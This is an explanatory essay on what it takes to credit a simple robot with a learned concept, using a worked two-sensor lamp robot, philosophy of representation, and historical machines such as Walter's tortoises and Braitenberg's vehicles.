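# When can a simple robot be said to have learned a concept?

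## What it means to ascribe a concept to a machine

After training, a small wheeled robot drives up to lights near walls and ignores lights in the open. Someone who has watched it for an afternoon says it has learned the concept "light near a wall".

To *ascribe* a concept to the robot is to say that it has a mental or representational property, on top of its habit of driving to certain lights. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about when such ascriptions are true of a system and when they are only a convenient way for an observer to talk. They have the same disagreement about honeybees. The remark about the robot could mean any of four things, and they differ a good deal in how much they claim:

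1. The robot's behaviour has a regularity. An observer can describe a pattern in what it does across situations (a *behavioural regularity*), namely that it goes to lights near walls and to no others.
2. The robot has a *detector*. Some state inside it reliably goes along with the presence of a light near a wall, and triggers the approach.
3. The robot has a *representation*, an internal state that stands for a light near a wall, that the robot uses as standing for one, and that can be wrong.
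4. The robot has a *concept*, a representation of that kind of thing which it can reuse in other tasks and combine with other representations.

### A thermostat, and a person who knows what heat is

An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts. The strip bends as it warms and straightens as it cools, until it closes a contact that turns on the heating. A lodger who never opens the casing can record the room temperature and the state of the heating for a week, and find that the heating runs whenever the room is below 19 degrees. His notes don't show what switches the heating, because in a house with cold nights and mild days, a clock timer would produce much the same record.

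When he takes the casing off, he finds a detector, a strip whose curve varies reliably with temperature and operates the switch. He can find out more exactly what the strip detects by holding a lamp under it. The heating then stays off while the rest of the room goes cold, because the strip bends with its own temperature, which usually matches the room's but is now higher.

Suppose a lamp warms the metal strip in a thermostat, so that the strip bends even though the room is cold. An engineer who installed the strip to keep the room warm may say that it is wrong about the room. It would be just as natural to say that it is right about the air next to the lamp, or that it isn't about anything and has simply bent. What a representation is about is its *content*. Everything the thermostat does fits several contents equally well, and philosophers have developed theories of content to try to decide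 between them in such cases.

A woman comes in from the snow, puts her hands under the tap and thinks the water is hot, but it is lukewarm. Her thought is about the water, and it is false. She pulls her hands back and warns her son, so she is using a representation of hot water even though the water isn't hot. Philosophers call this *misrepresentation*. A minute later she tries the tap again and corrects herself.

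She also has the concept, in the everyday sense of knowing what heat is. She leaves soup to cool, wonders whether the flat upstairs is warmer than hers, and can tell a child that the iron was hot an hour ago. All of these use the same representation of heat, alongside representations of soup, flats and irons. The four claims are ordered by how much an observer has to establish, but they are not strictly nested, since she can also think about the temperature at the centre of the sun, for which she has no detector. Ascribing a concept, to her or to a machine, is separate from ascribing experience, such as the feeling of heat.

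### How researchers use the word "representation"

Brain scientists often talk about representations, but their usage gives only limited help in distinguishing a detector from a representation. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, surveyed working scientists because, he complained, the field had no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the term instead of asking them to define it. Each participant read four short stories about a recording from someone's brain during a picture-viewing task, then rated several descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree): that it represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, carries information about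 it, processes it or responds to it. The survey was completed by 736 people, and after exclusions the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

Three of the stories came in two versions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The activity came from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area.
- The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well.
- The story stopped at a perfect correlation with the stimulus, or added that a wider network uses the area's response.

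The remaining story had one version, in which an area that responds to faces responds, once, to a house.

In a survey, an overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether a particular brain response represents the stimulus, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed, though they readily accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". Their ratings of "represents" clustered around the midpoint rather than splitting into two confident camps. It made very little difference whether the response came from a neuron or a brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say that the area represents the stimulus when it responded only to faces, but the shift among neuroscientists was not statistically significant. Whether a wider network used the response had no detectable effect on ratings of "represents".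 Both groups leaned against calling a stray response to a house a misrepresentation.

Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the working notion of representation is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke carries information about a fire, and tree rings about the age of a tree, but unlike a map, neither can be wrong. On this account, the bent strip in the thermostat seems more like smoke than like a map, at least until someone gives a reason to count it as wrong when it doesn't match the temperature of the whole room. The middling scores could also reflect caution, since a careful scientist who has read one paragraph about one brain area wants more data before saying anything. The story about the wider network is some evidence against this explanation, because it supplied some of the missing data and "represents" scored no better.

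It is less clear what should follow from the result. Favela and Machery proposed either reforming the notion or eliminating it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary under the same title, accepts their finding but denies that either remedy follows. Scientists model traffic with fluid mechanics, and a survey asking them whether traffic *is* a fluid would miss what the notion of a fluid does for them. That is a fair defence of the word's usefulness, but Richmond did not set out to show that the word is true of anything, and the difficulty with the robot is whether the word is true of it. By the time of a podcast discussion, Brain Inspired's *Representations in Minds and Brains* (2025), Machery had warmed to the idea that the vagueness is useful, much as a loose sense of "gene" lets different kinds of biologist talk to each other. Favela would still drop the term. The neuroscientist John Krakauer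 found the dispute irritating and said that a week on a neurology ward would end anyone's doubts about mental representations. Perhaps it would, but nobody in this dispute needs convincing that people have them, and the hard cases are closer to the strip than to the woman at the tap.

### Evans's generality constraint

Beyond having a representation that can be wrong, the best-known requirement for having concepts is the *generality constraint*, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. Someone who can think that the water is hot and that the plate is cracked must also be able to think that the plate is hot, even if she never has occasion to. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as cracked water. With concepts of ten things and ten properties, she can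 form up to a hundred thoughts from twenty parts. A thermostat can't combine parts in this way. Its metal strip has a different curve for each temperature, but no part of the strip stands for the room as opposed to the hall, or for being hot as opposed to being cracked.

The phrase "light near a wall" combines "light", "near" and "wall". If the robot has the concept that the phrase suggests, it should be able to use these parts in other combinations, such as a light near a box or a box near a wall.

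It is harder to say how much use is required, because Evans's wording leaves three things open. Clapp and Duhau identify them in *Varieties of the generality constraint*: what sort of ability "can" refers to, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the recombinations a thinker has to manage. The strictest reading of all three makes the constraint implausible even for ordinary people, and Evans himself allowed that it may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". The constraint becomes trivial if all three are read as loosely as possible. A program that prints every pairing from a list of nouns and a list of adjectives will produce "the plate is hot" without any grasp of what would make it true, so a test for machines has to check more than whether the output is well formed.

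*Putting Thoughts to Work* (Camp 2009), as Clapp and Duhau read it, sets a demanding requirement: a creature must be able to think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. *Concepts as plug-and-play devices* (Shea 2022) makes a similar point about research on people, which has mostly studied how they categorise what is in front of them. People also use concepts to work out what to do when nothing in front of them prompts it. For example, a woman lying in bed can wonder whether she left the iron on, whereas a metal strip that bends with heat responds only to the heat that reaches it.

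### Kirsh's case against concept-free robots

Evans was writing about human thought, but the question of what needs concepts also arose in robotics. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building insect-like machines out of many small control circuits, each sensitive to a few features of its surroundings. He held that most human activity (97 per cent was the figure in dispute) needs no concepts either. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals covary with edges and other features of the world, so if covariation is enough for representation, Brooks uses representations too. On Kirsh's account, the robots lack the capacity to predicate, that is, to identify a property that several objects share and to consider that other objects might have it as well. He would accept any architecture that could systematically join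 a state for a subject to a state for a property, whether or not it contained symbols.

Kirsh granted that a machine can do a lot without concepts. In a building where the doors have right angles, a robot might find them by looking for a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. Those corners identify all the doors and nothing else, as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a new kind of door. Similarly, a robot that collects Coke cans might move its hand toward a streak of red. Picking up a coffee cup is essentially the same task, but the cup has no red streak, so the controller would need more engineering to do it. A system that represents both objects more abstractly, by what matters for grasping, could apply the same skill to the cup.

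Kirsh listed other benefits of having concepts, including inferring unseen properties, taking advice and reasoning about causes. A person uses a cloth to pick up a pan fresh from the oven because she infers that it is hot, although it looks like any other pan. Kirsh's example is a child who does not hit a dog because it would hurt. A person can also take advice, so being told "the oven has been on" changes what she does next. When the heating runs and the room stays cold, a thermostat can only keep its contact closed, whereas a person can consider an open window or an empty tank. Kirsh's radio repairman reasons about causes in the same way once the standard fixes have failed.

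Much of this argument rests on Kirsh finding it hard to see how a system without concepts could do the same, and he admitted that he had only intuitions about whether people have time to consult memory before they act. The argument also concerns a whole range of abilities and gives no reason to think that any single behaviour requires a concept. Driving to a light near a wall looks like the kind of task that Kirsh was willing to leave to Brooks, since the robot can sense whatever it needs to know when it acts.

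### Concepts without full recombination

Not everyone accepts that concepts require this much structure. Researchers who study animals often speak of a concept when an animal's responses generalise across a category, without requiring recombination. Kirsh himself thought that dogs may have elements of the capacity, that chimpanzees have it and that praying mantises do not, which suggests that it is more a matter of degree than of crossing a threshold.

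Carruthers (2012) goes further and argues that invertebrates have genuine concepts. He distinguishes several versions of the generality constraint, dismisses some as ill-motivated, and argues that the rest support this claim. According to Clapp and Duhau, the version he favours requires only that a thinker be capable of some of the recombinations. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) responds to Carruthers's earlier case for bees by arguing that bees fail the constraint and that their supposed concepts also fail on individuation, or what makes a concept the one it is. Between these positions, *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

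The main question is how many recombinations, and perhaps which kinds, a robot must manage to count as having a concept. If one is enough, a robot that also managed boxes near walls might qualify. If every sensible one is necessary, some people would not. An experiment can show which recombinations a given system manages, which is more informative than deciding where the word "concept" should start to apply, a matter no experiment can settle.

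### What "learned" adds

The observer also said that the robot had *learned* its concept. To learn, in the broad sense, is to change because of experience, and many such changes produce no concept. Some newer thermostats record when people turn the dial and adjust their heating schedule to match. They have learned something about the household, but their temperature detector is the same as before. A child who finds out that the left-hand tap runs hot has learned a fact, using a concept she already had. A pupil who used to treat heat and temperature as one thing, and comes to distinguish them, is a better candidate for having acquired a concept.

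In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2011) argues that some conceptual representations are innate. If so, a creature can have a concept it never learned, so whether it has a concept and whether it learned that concept are separate questions. Carey also holds that conceptual development consists of episodes of qualitative change, which involve more than gradually accumulating facts or sharpening responses.

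To say that a robot "has learned the concept" is to claim both that training caused a change in the robot and that the training produced a concept. These claims need separate checks. Comparing the robot with an untrained copy would show whether training changed its behaviour, but not what the training produced. If training only strengthened a link between the robot's sensors and its wheels, the robot has learned to approach lights near walls without acquiring the concept.

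## A robot that approaches lights near walls

A made-up example shows how a strengthened link between a robot's sensors and wheels can produce everything the observer saw. Its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

The robot has two sensors. One measures light and gives a reading L, which is 0 in the dark and 1 beside any lamp in the training room. The other sends out infrared light and measures how much comes back. As Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) explain, this gives a rough measure of distance, because nearer objects reflect more. Its reading P is 0 on open floor and 1 beside the room's white walls. Both readings feed a single unit, a crude artificial neuron, which fires if

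wL·L + wP·P > 1

When the unit fires, the robot drives to the lamp. The weights wL and wP set how much each reading counts.

Both weights start at 0, so at first the unit never fires. The trainer puts the robot in four situations, with or without a lamp and with or without a wall. Whenever the unit fails to fire beside a lamp near a wall, where L and P are both 1, the trainer raises each weight by 0.2. The total in that situation rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, so after three corrections both weights are 0.6 and the unit fires. A lamp on open floor or a wall with no lamp gives only 0.6, and having neither gives 0, so the unit does not fire in those situations. The robot now handles all four situations correctly. An untrained copy never approaches anything, so the training made the difference.

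Any pair of weights would pass as long as neither is above 1 and their sum is more than 1. With weights of 0.95 for light and 0.1 for walls, the robot would look just as well trained, but it would approach a lamp on open floor that was only 6 per cent brighter than the usual ones.

### Lamps and walls that were not in the training room

If the robot goes to lights near walls and to no others, it should do so with unfamiliar lamps and walls too. It doesn't.

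The robot drives to a brighter lamp, with a reading of 2, in the middle of the floor, because the total is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 even with no wall nearby. It does not approach a dim lamp with a reading of 0.5 right beside a white wall, where the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. It also does not approach a normal lamp beside a dark wall, because the dark surface reflects less infrared, so P is only 0.3 and the total is 0.78.

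With both weights at 0.6, the unit fires whenever L + P is more than about 1.67, regardless of which sensor supplies the total. A bright enough light can therefore make it fire when there is no wall nearby.

More training would help a little. Suppose the trainer makes a fourth correction, this time beside the dark wall, and both weights rise to 0.8. The lamp by the dark wall now gives 1.04 and the dim lamp gives 1.2, so the robot approaches both, and it still handles the original four situations. But it now also approaches any lamp on open floor with a reading above 1.25, whereas before the reading had to be above 1.67. Further corrections can't remove this error. The light weight has to be above 0, or a lamp would make no difference beside a wall, and for any light weight above 0 some lamp is bright enough to fire the unit without a wall nearby, so a designer could at best make such lamps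 rare.

### A second controller

An engineer builds another robot with the same sensors and wheels but a different controller. It has a "wall" unit that switches on when P is above 0.5 and a "light" unit that switches on when L is above 0.4. The robot drives to the lamp only when both are on. This is the AND controller, and the trained one is the summing controller. Nobody could tell the two controllers apart by how the robots behave in the training room.

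| Situation | L | P | 0.6L + 0.6P | Summing controller | AND controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lamp nor wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays | stays |
| Lamp on open floor | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | stays | stays |
| Wall, no lamp | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | stays | stays |
| Lamp beside a white wall | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | approaches | approaches |
| Bright lamp on open floor | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | approaches | stays |
| Dim lamp beside a white wall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | stays | approaches |
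| Lamp beside a dark wall | 1 | 0.3 | 0.78 | stays | stays |

The controllers agree on the upper four rows, which are the training situations. They differ on the bright lamp and the dim lamp, where the AND controller behaves as expected of a robot that "goes to lights near walls". Both controllers fail at the dark wall. The two lamps and the dark wall are transfer tests, which present cues separately or at new strengths after training that always presented them together. Researchers have run such tests on real animals and machines.

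So the observer's phrase fits the AND controller better, but that controller has learned nothing, because the engineer set its thresholds by hand. The summing controller did learn, but it learned a pair of weights that make light and walls interchangeable. The observer's whole remark isn't true of either robot, although it seemed equally apt for both in the training room.

### Reusing the wall unit

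Suppose the engineer also wants the robot to park against a wall when its battery runs low. With the AND controller, the engineer can add one connection that turns on the brakes when the battery signal and the wall unit are both on. The engineer doesn't have to specify again what counts as a wall.

The robot's mistakes show that parking and approaching lamps depend on the same wall unit. The robot fails to park beside dark walls and fails to approach lamps beside them. If the engineer lowers the wall unit's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 to fix the parking, the robot also begins to approach lamps beside dark walls, even though the part of the controller that deals with lamps hasn't changed.

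The summing controller has no such unit to share. Its total is 0.6 for both a bare wall and a lamp on open floor, so a parking circuit that used the total would confuse the two. The engineer could run a new wire from the infrared sensor and train a new weight for parking. That would work, and one could fairly object that both robots therefore have wall information available. But a later correction to the parking weight would not change how the robot treats lamps, because the two skills would use the same sensor without a common standard for what counts as a wall.

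Reuse of this kind is a modest step towards a concept. The engineer chose to reuse the wall unit, and a robot that learned to park by drawing on its own wall unit would be a stronger case. The reuse also covers only two tasks. The AND controller does not fully meet Evans's generality constraint, which requires parts that recombine freely. It has a part for "light" and a part for "wall", but none for "box", and none for "near" that it could apply to other pairs of things.

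### Who owns the representation?

When the observer says "light near a wall", the phrase may describe something in the robot, something in the engineer's plans, or only something in the observer's notes. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) proposed asking of any such program whether the representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer. The *frame-of-reference problem* is the risk of mistaking an observer's or designer's description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. Clancey thought cognitive scientists had been making this mistake for years. Since the mid-1970s, most of them had explained intelligent behaviour by knowledge stored in the head, while newer robots behaved in complex ways without a full map of the world.

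He also asked where a robot's knowledge is, and sorted the work of the time by its answer.

Most researchers had put the knowledge in the robot's memory, as maps, grammars and scripts of typical activities that the program consulted to decide what to do. A lamp robot built this way would store a map of the room and an instruction to approach any lamp near a wall. Deleting the instruction would stop the behaviour, which is a good reason to say that the robot owns the representation. Neither of the controllers above contains such an instruction.

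Others put the knowledge in the designer's specification. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, analysed a machine's knowledge as a relation between its states and the states of its environment over time. A designer can write that relation in logic and derive from it a circuit that need not contain any sentence about the world. For the lamp robot, the specification might be that the motor signal is on exactly when a lamp stands near a wall, given that all lamps read 1 and all walls are white. Both controllers meet this specification, but the summing controller stops meeting it once someone brightens a lamp on open floor, although nothing inside the controller has changed.

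Philip Agre wrote a program that played a video game in which kicked ice cubes destroy bees. For him, the knowledge lay in maintaining a relation with the surroundings. The program identified things by their part in what it was doing, with labels like "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with", rather than keeping a neutral list of ice cubes and their positions. Clancey called such representations *indexical* and *functional*, since what they refer to depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. A similar label for the lamp robot would be "the light I can sense while a surface is close to me", which is nearer to what its sensors deliver than "light near a wall".

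The remaining possibility is that the knowledge is in the observer. Clancey's example was AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen. Viewers see figures standing in a garden, some behind others. The program follows two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough empty space for the next figure, and keeps no image of the drawing. Those constraints produce the arrangement that viewers see as depth.

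Clancey's question can have different answers for different parts of the phrase "a light near a wall". With the summing controller, the trainer and the observer both have the idea of a light near a wall, and the robot has a total that matches it in one room. With the AND controller, the robot has separate states for the light and the wall, and the engineer and the observer supply the idea of "near".

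### Perspective, behaviour and complexity

Nine years later, Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, divided the frame-of-reference problem into three issues, each corresponding to a different mistake an observer of the robot could make.

The *perspective issue* is that an observer's view of an agent differs from the agent's own, and that a description of the agent from outside must not be mistaken for the mechanism inside it. Pfeifer and Scheier add that an observer can still try to work out what the world is like from the agent's position. Doing this for the lamp robot reveals an error that the earlier tests missed. The observer uses "near" to describe the distance between the lamp and the wall, but the infrared sensor measures how close the *robot* is to a wall. In training the robot was always right beside the lamp, so the two distances varied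 together. If the robot is instead against a white wall, and a powerful lamp far away in the middle of the floor gives a reading of 1 from there, then L and P are both 1, and either controller sends the robot across the room towards a lamp that is not near any wall.

The engineer also chose the name "wall unit". The unit responds to reflected infrared, so a white box would switch it on too. Telling walls from other things by infrared is hard. Pfeifer and Scheier describe an experiment by Nolfi, who put a small robot in front of walls and small cylinders and recorded its six infrared sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances. He then trained neural networks to tell walls from cylinders using a single set of readings at a time. Networks that connected the sensors directly to the output classified 22 per cent of the sets correctly, and networks with an extra layer in between averaged 35 per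 cent. In many cases the object was out of range or behind the robot, but the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object, because the readings were ambiguous. The wall unit uses much less information than these networks did, since it only compares one reading with 0.5.

The *behaviour-versus-mechanism issue* is that behaviour always comes from an agent together with its surroundings, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain it. Leave the summing controller's weights at 0.6 and change only the lamps:

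- In a room where every lamp reads 0.5, the robot ignores them all.
- Where every lamp reads 1, it goes to those near walls.
- Where every lamp reads 2, it goes to every lamp.

Observers in the three rooms would each describe the robot differently. In *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, Pfeifer calls it a category error to reduce behaviour to internal mechanism. This example shows why, because a robot with these weights "goes to lights near walls" only in a room with suitable lamps.

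*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter, warns against assuming that each named behaviour has its own internal part. It gives the example of a rat or a robot that follows a wall. An observer might suppose that it has a module for wall following, but observers decide where one behaviour ends and the next begins. A friend who leaves a cafeteria can be described as "going to class", "avoiding a chair" or "moving the left leg forward", and nothing guarantees that any of these has its own module.

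Verschure and Althaus (1999), in *The study of learning and problem solving using artificial devices*, describe a robot that resembles the invented one fairly closely, and whose designers knew how it worked. Its short-range sensors triggered built-in reactions, so it turned away after a collision and turned towards a target when it sensed the gradient the target gave off. As it moved about, it learned to link these reactions to readings from its longer-range sensors. During learning it often sensed a target's gradient while travelling parallel to a wall, so it came to link the readings that walls produced with the approach reaction. Later it turned towards walls in other places too. When it came too close, it turned away again because of what it had learned from earlier collisions. It followed the wall by alternating between the two reactions.

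This robot learned to follow walls by treating readings from walls as it treated signs of a target, and strong readings also as signs of a collision. It did not learn a separate wall-following rule. This explanation implies that wall following would not have developed in the same way if the designers had kept targets away from walls during learning. Someone who assumed the robot had a wall-following rule would have no reason to expect that.

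The *complexity issue* is that a simple mechanism can produce complicated behaviour. Pfeifer and Scheier illustrate this with Herbert Simon's example of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's path winds because of the pebbles and puddles, but the ant may be doing little more than turning right when something is on its left, and left when something is on its right. An ant a hundred times larger, following the same rules, would walk nearly straight because the pebbles would no longer be obstacles. Simple behaviour can also come from a complicated mechanism. Moving a hand in a straight line, for example, takes more control than it appears to.

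A map of the lamp robot's path over an afternoon would look much like the ant's, with detours to some lamps and not to others, but two weights and a threshold account for its choices. The observer's wording can mislead in the same way, because a phrase with three parts makes it easy to expect three corresponding parts in the robot, when the summing controller computes a single total.

### Is any description of the robot objective?

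Clancey warned people not to confuse descriptions with mechanisms, and he also held that no description of a robot is objective, including the engineer's. What people notice in a machine's behaviour depends on their expectations and purposes. He argued that this applies to specifications too, because a specification's meaning changes with the interpretation of whoever wrote it. He criticised Rosenschein for continuing to speak of an objective physical reality, as if writing the designer's view in logic made it more than the designer's view. For support, he cited Niels Bohr's remark that physics is about what we can say about nature, not how nature is.

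Much of this is true of the lamp robot. The trainer decided when the unit was "wrongly" silent. Before any training began, someone chose to give the robot a light sensor and an infrared sensor, and to call one of the readings wall proximity. Verschure and Althaus see a general problem with this, since the categories a designer builds in may not match the world in which the robot has to act. Clancey suggested that, in a strict sense, the robots he discussed react to their sensors but never perceive, because they never form new ways of seeing the world. The same is true of the summing controller, since its training adjusted two weights but did not enable it to make any new distinctions.

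But it doesn't follow that every description of the robot is as good as every other. Consider three descriptions of the summing controller:

- It goes to lights near walls.
- It goes when P is above 0.5 and L is above 0.4.
- It goes when L + P is above 1.67.

All of the descriptions fit what happened in training. Only the last predicts that the robot will approach a bright lamp on open floor, which it does. Observers can see this whether they think of the lamps as food or as furniture. People choose descriptions to suit their purposes, but those purposes don't affect whether the robot approaches the lamp.

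Clancey could answer that "the wheels turned" is itself a description. It is, but the rival observers agree on it, and that is enough for them to find out which of their other descriptions fails. Pfeifer and Bongard similarly overstate their case about Puppy, a four-legged robot whose shoulder and hip joints swing back and forth while springs and friction turn the motion into a run. They write that the running "is entirely in the head of the observer". Puppy may well contain nothing that represents running, but its feet still strike the floor in a certain order, and a pressure plate would record this with nobody watching.

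Clancey's position also has an internal difficulty. His main conclusion was that most existing cognitive models describe patterns that an observer sees, not mechanisms inside the agent that cause its behaviour. This is a claim about what is inside the agent, and he has no grounds for it if no description of the inside is more accurate than another. His useful warning needs only the weaker premise that descriptions of behaviour and descriptions of mechanism answer different questions, and that a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other.

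The exchange that followed was mostly about that weaker premise. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993), the same Simon who wrote about the ant, replied to the whole movement Clancey was defending. They argued that the new robots were thoroughly symbolic and representational. By a symbol they meant a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns, that affects what the system does, and that designates something, such as an object, a sensory pattern or an action. They allowed for mistakes, since a system may form the symbol for a cat when there is no cat. The wall unit in the AND controller arguably counts as a symbol in this sense. But the definition is easy to satisfy, like Kirsh's point about wires that covary with edges, and the firing of the summing unit might satisfy it too. Vera and Simon also required a memory that stores symbols and structures made from them, and neither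 lamp robot has one.

Clancey, in *Situated Action*, a response to their article, accepted that symbolic models are valuable as psychological descriptions and that, in a stable environment, such a model can even control a useful robot. He denied that this makes the model equivalent to the mechanism people have. This position is more defensible than the one from 1989, and the lamp robots support it. In the training room, the rule "approach if light and wall" perfectly predicts what the summing controller does. An engineer could replace the controller with a program that follows this rule, and the robot would behave the same way in that room, but the rule would still be the wrong account of how the original controller worked.

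Pfeifer and Scheier concede that the dispute over where description ends and mechanism begins is unresolved, and that with an ant, description may be all anyone has. They think robots are different because someone has built the mechanism. This helps with the lamp robots, because the engineer knows without testing that one controller adds two readings and the other compares each with a threshold. It would help less with a network whose thousands of weights were set by training, since its builders could read every weight and still not know what the weights did together.

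Knowing all the wiring doesn't settle what the wall unit represents, just as it didn't for the thermostat's strip. Two observers can both predict that an infrared torch will switch the unit on in the middle of the floor and still disagree about whether the unit has made a mistake.

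## Walter's tortoises and Braitenberg's vehicles

For more than seventy years, people have described machines about as simple as the lamp robot in mental terms, including some who built the machines and knew exactly how they worked. In December 1949, W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two light-seeking robots, which he called tortoises and named Elmer and Elsie. According to Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, Walter wanted to test whether brains' complex behavior depends on how richly their parts are connected as well as how many there are. He could not build a model with ten billion cells, so he used only two cells in his.

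In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) listed the tortoise's working parts as two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. One receptor is a photocell that shares a spindle with the front wheel, so it always faces the way the wheel points. The other is a switch that closes when something pushes the tortoise's shell out of place. The "nerve cells" are two valves (vacuum tubes), which amplify the photocell's signal one after the other. The effectors are a motor that drives the front wheel and a motor that steers by rotating the spindle in one direction.

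Each valve operates a relay, a switch that sends current to either the driving motor or the steering motor. Relay 1 supplies half power and relay 2 full power. Relay 1 responds to the signal after one stage of amplification, so only a bright light moves it. Relay 2 responds after both stages, so a moderate light is enough.

| Light on the photocell | Relay 1 (half power) | Relay 2 (full power) | What the tortoise does |
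|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | driving | steering | moves slowly in loops |
| Moderate | driving | driving | runs ahead at full speed without steering |
| Bright | steering | driving | keeps its speed and veers away |

The tortoise rarely heads straight for a lamp. When light reaches the photocell, the steering motor stops and leaves the wheel at whatever angle it had, so the tortoise usually drifts off course. Once light no longer reaches the photocell, the motor starts again, and the next run is straighter. Close to a bright lamp, the tortoise veers off and ends up circling.

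When the shell touches an obstacle, the switch feeds the second valve's output back into the first. The two valves then oscillate about once a second between the settings for dark and bright, so the tortoise alternately pushes and turns until it is free. Lamps do not attract it during this time.

Walter wrote of exploration, discernment and free choice, but he was also good at explaining the behaviour he described in these terms mechanically. A tortoise placed between two equal lamps does not get stuck, because its turning photocell detects one lamp before the other. According to notes from his institute, choosing between equal attractions therefore takes no mysterious power, only "an ability to change a point of view". The same notes describe a tortoise that pushes light objects aside on its way to a lamp and sometimes seems to arrange them neatly against the wall. They attribute this seemingly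 sensible tidiness to the interaction of simple reflexes.

### The tortoise in front of a mirror

Walter fitted a small lamp to the front of each tortoise to show when the steering motor was running. When a tortoise faces a mirror, the lamp's reflection reaches the photocell and relay 2 switches over. This stops the steering motor and puts out the lamp. With no light on the photocell, relay 2 switches back, the steering motor starts, and the lamp comes on again.

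Walter wrote that the result was a machine "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". In 1950 he said that a biologist who saw an animal behave this way could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In a talk a few years later, which *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces, he admitted that the behaviour had surprised him, although he ought to have been able to predict it. He said he took it seriously because it happened always and only when the machine was responding to itself.

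Even if he was right about that, someone with a torch could produce the same flicker without a mirror, by shining it at the photocell whenever the tortoise's lamp was lit and switching it off whenever the lamp went out. Relay 2 switches over for any moderate light, and no part of the circuit registers that the light is coming and going in step with the lamp. Walter noticed that pattern himself, from across the room. A defender of Walter could say that the tortoise would be responding to its own effect on the torch-holder, but it would not be perceiving that effect, and a text from his institute suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the environment.

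There is also some doubt about whether the dance happened as Walter described it. Holland examined a photograph of Elsie at a mirror, taken with a long exposure so that a candle on the robot's back traced its path. The candle and its reflection are much brighter than the small lamp, and they don't go out when relay 2 switches over. The path alternates regularly between approaching and backing off, unlike the irregular path in the drawing Walter published in 1950. Holland thinks Elsie was probably driving at the reflected candle and bumping into the glass. He says there may have been a real mirror dance, but this photograph does not record one. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reports second-hand that researchers in Bristol could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour with replicas.

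So there is only weak evidence that the tortoises even consistently behaved as if they recognised themselves. The machines were unreliable, and the people filming them wanted a good show. In a BBC newsreel, Elsie heads straight for its hutch to recharge, and Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to make it do so.

### Two sensors and two motors

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist who had spent years counting fibres and synapses in the brains of flies and mice, published *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* in 1984. The vehicles are imaginary, though many people have since built them. Shalizi's *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* describes how Braitenberg starts with very simple machines and complicates them until we cannot resist describing them in mental terms.

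The best-known vehicles have two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of two rear wheels. Each sensor connects either to the motor on its own side or to the one on the opposite side. More light either speeds that motor up or slows it down, which makes four possible vehicles.

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left of a vehicle, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor reads 0.4. If light speeds up a motor, the motor's speed equals the reading of the sensor connected to it, and if light slows it down, the speed is 1 minus that reading. A vehicle turns away from its faster wheel.

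| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light | Left motor | Right motor | Turns | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | same side | speeds up | 0.8 | 0.4 | right, away from the lamp | a coward |
| 2b | crossed | speeds up | 0.4 | 0.8 | left, towards it | aggressive |
| 3a | same side | slows down | 0.2 | 0.6 | left, towards it | loves it |
| 3b | crossed | slows down | 0.6 | 0.2 | right, away from it | an explorer |

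Vehicle 2a looks afraid because it moves fast near the lamp, turns away, and slows down in the dark. Vehicle 2b turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches until it hits the lamp, "as if it wanted to destroy" it. Vehicle 3a also turns towards the lamp, but it slows down as it approaches and comes to rest facing it, in what Braitenberg called quiet admiration. Vehicle 3b lingers near the lamp, turns away from it, and may speed up towards another lamp.

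Braitenberg then gave vehicle 3c four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, each with its own wiring. It turns away from hot places and smashes light bulbs, and he said that one could not help admitting it had values and even knowledge. He was at least partly teasing the reader. Before introducing any of the vehicles, he had warned that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

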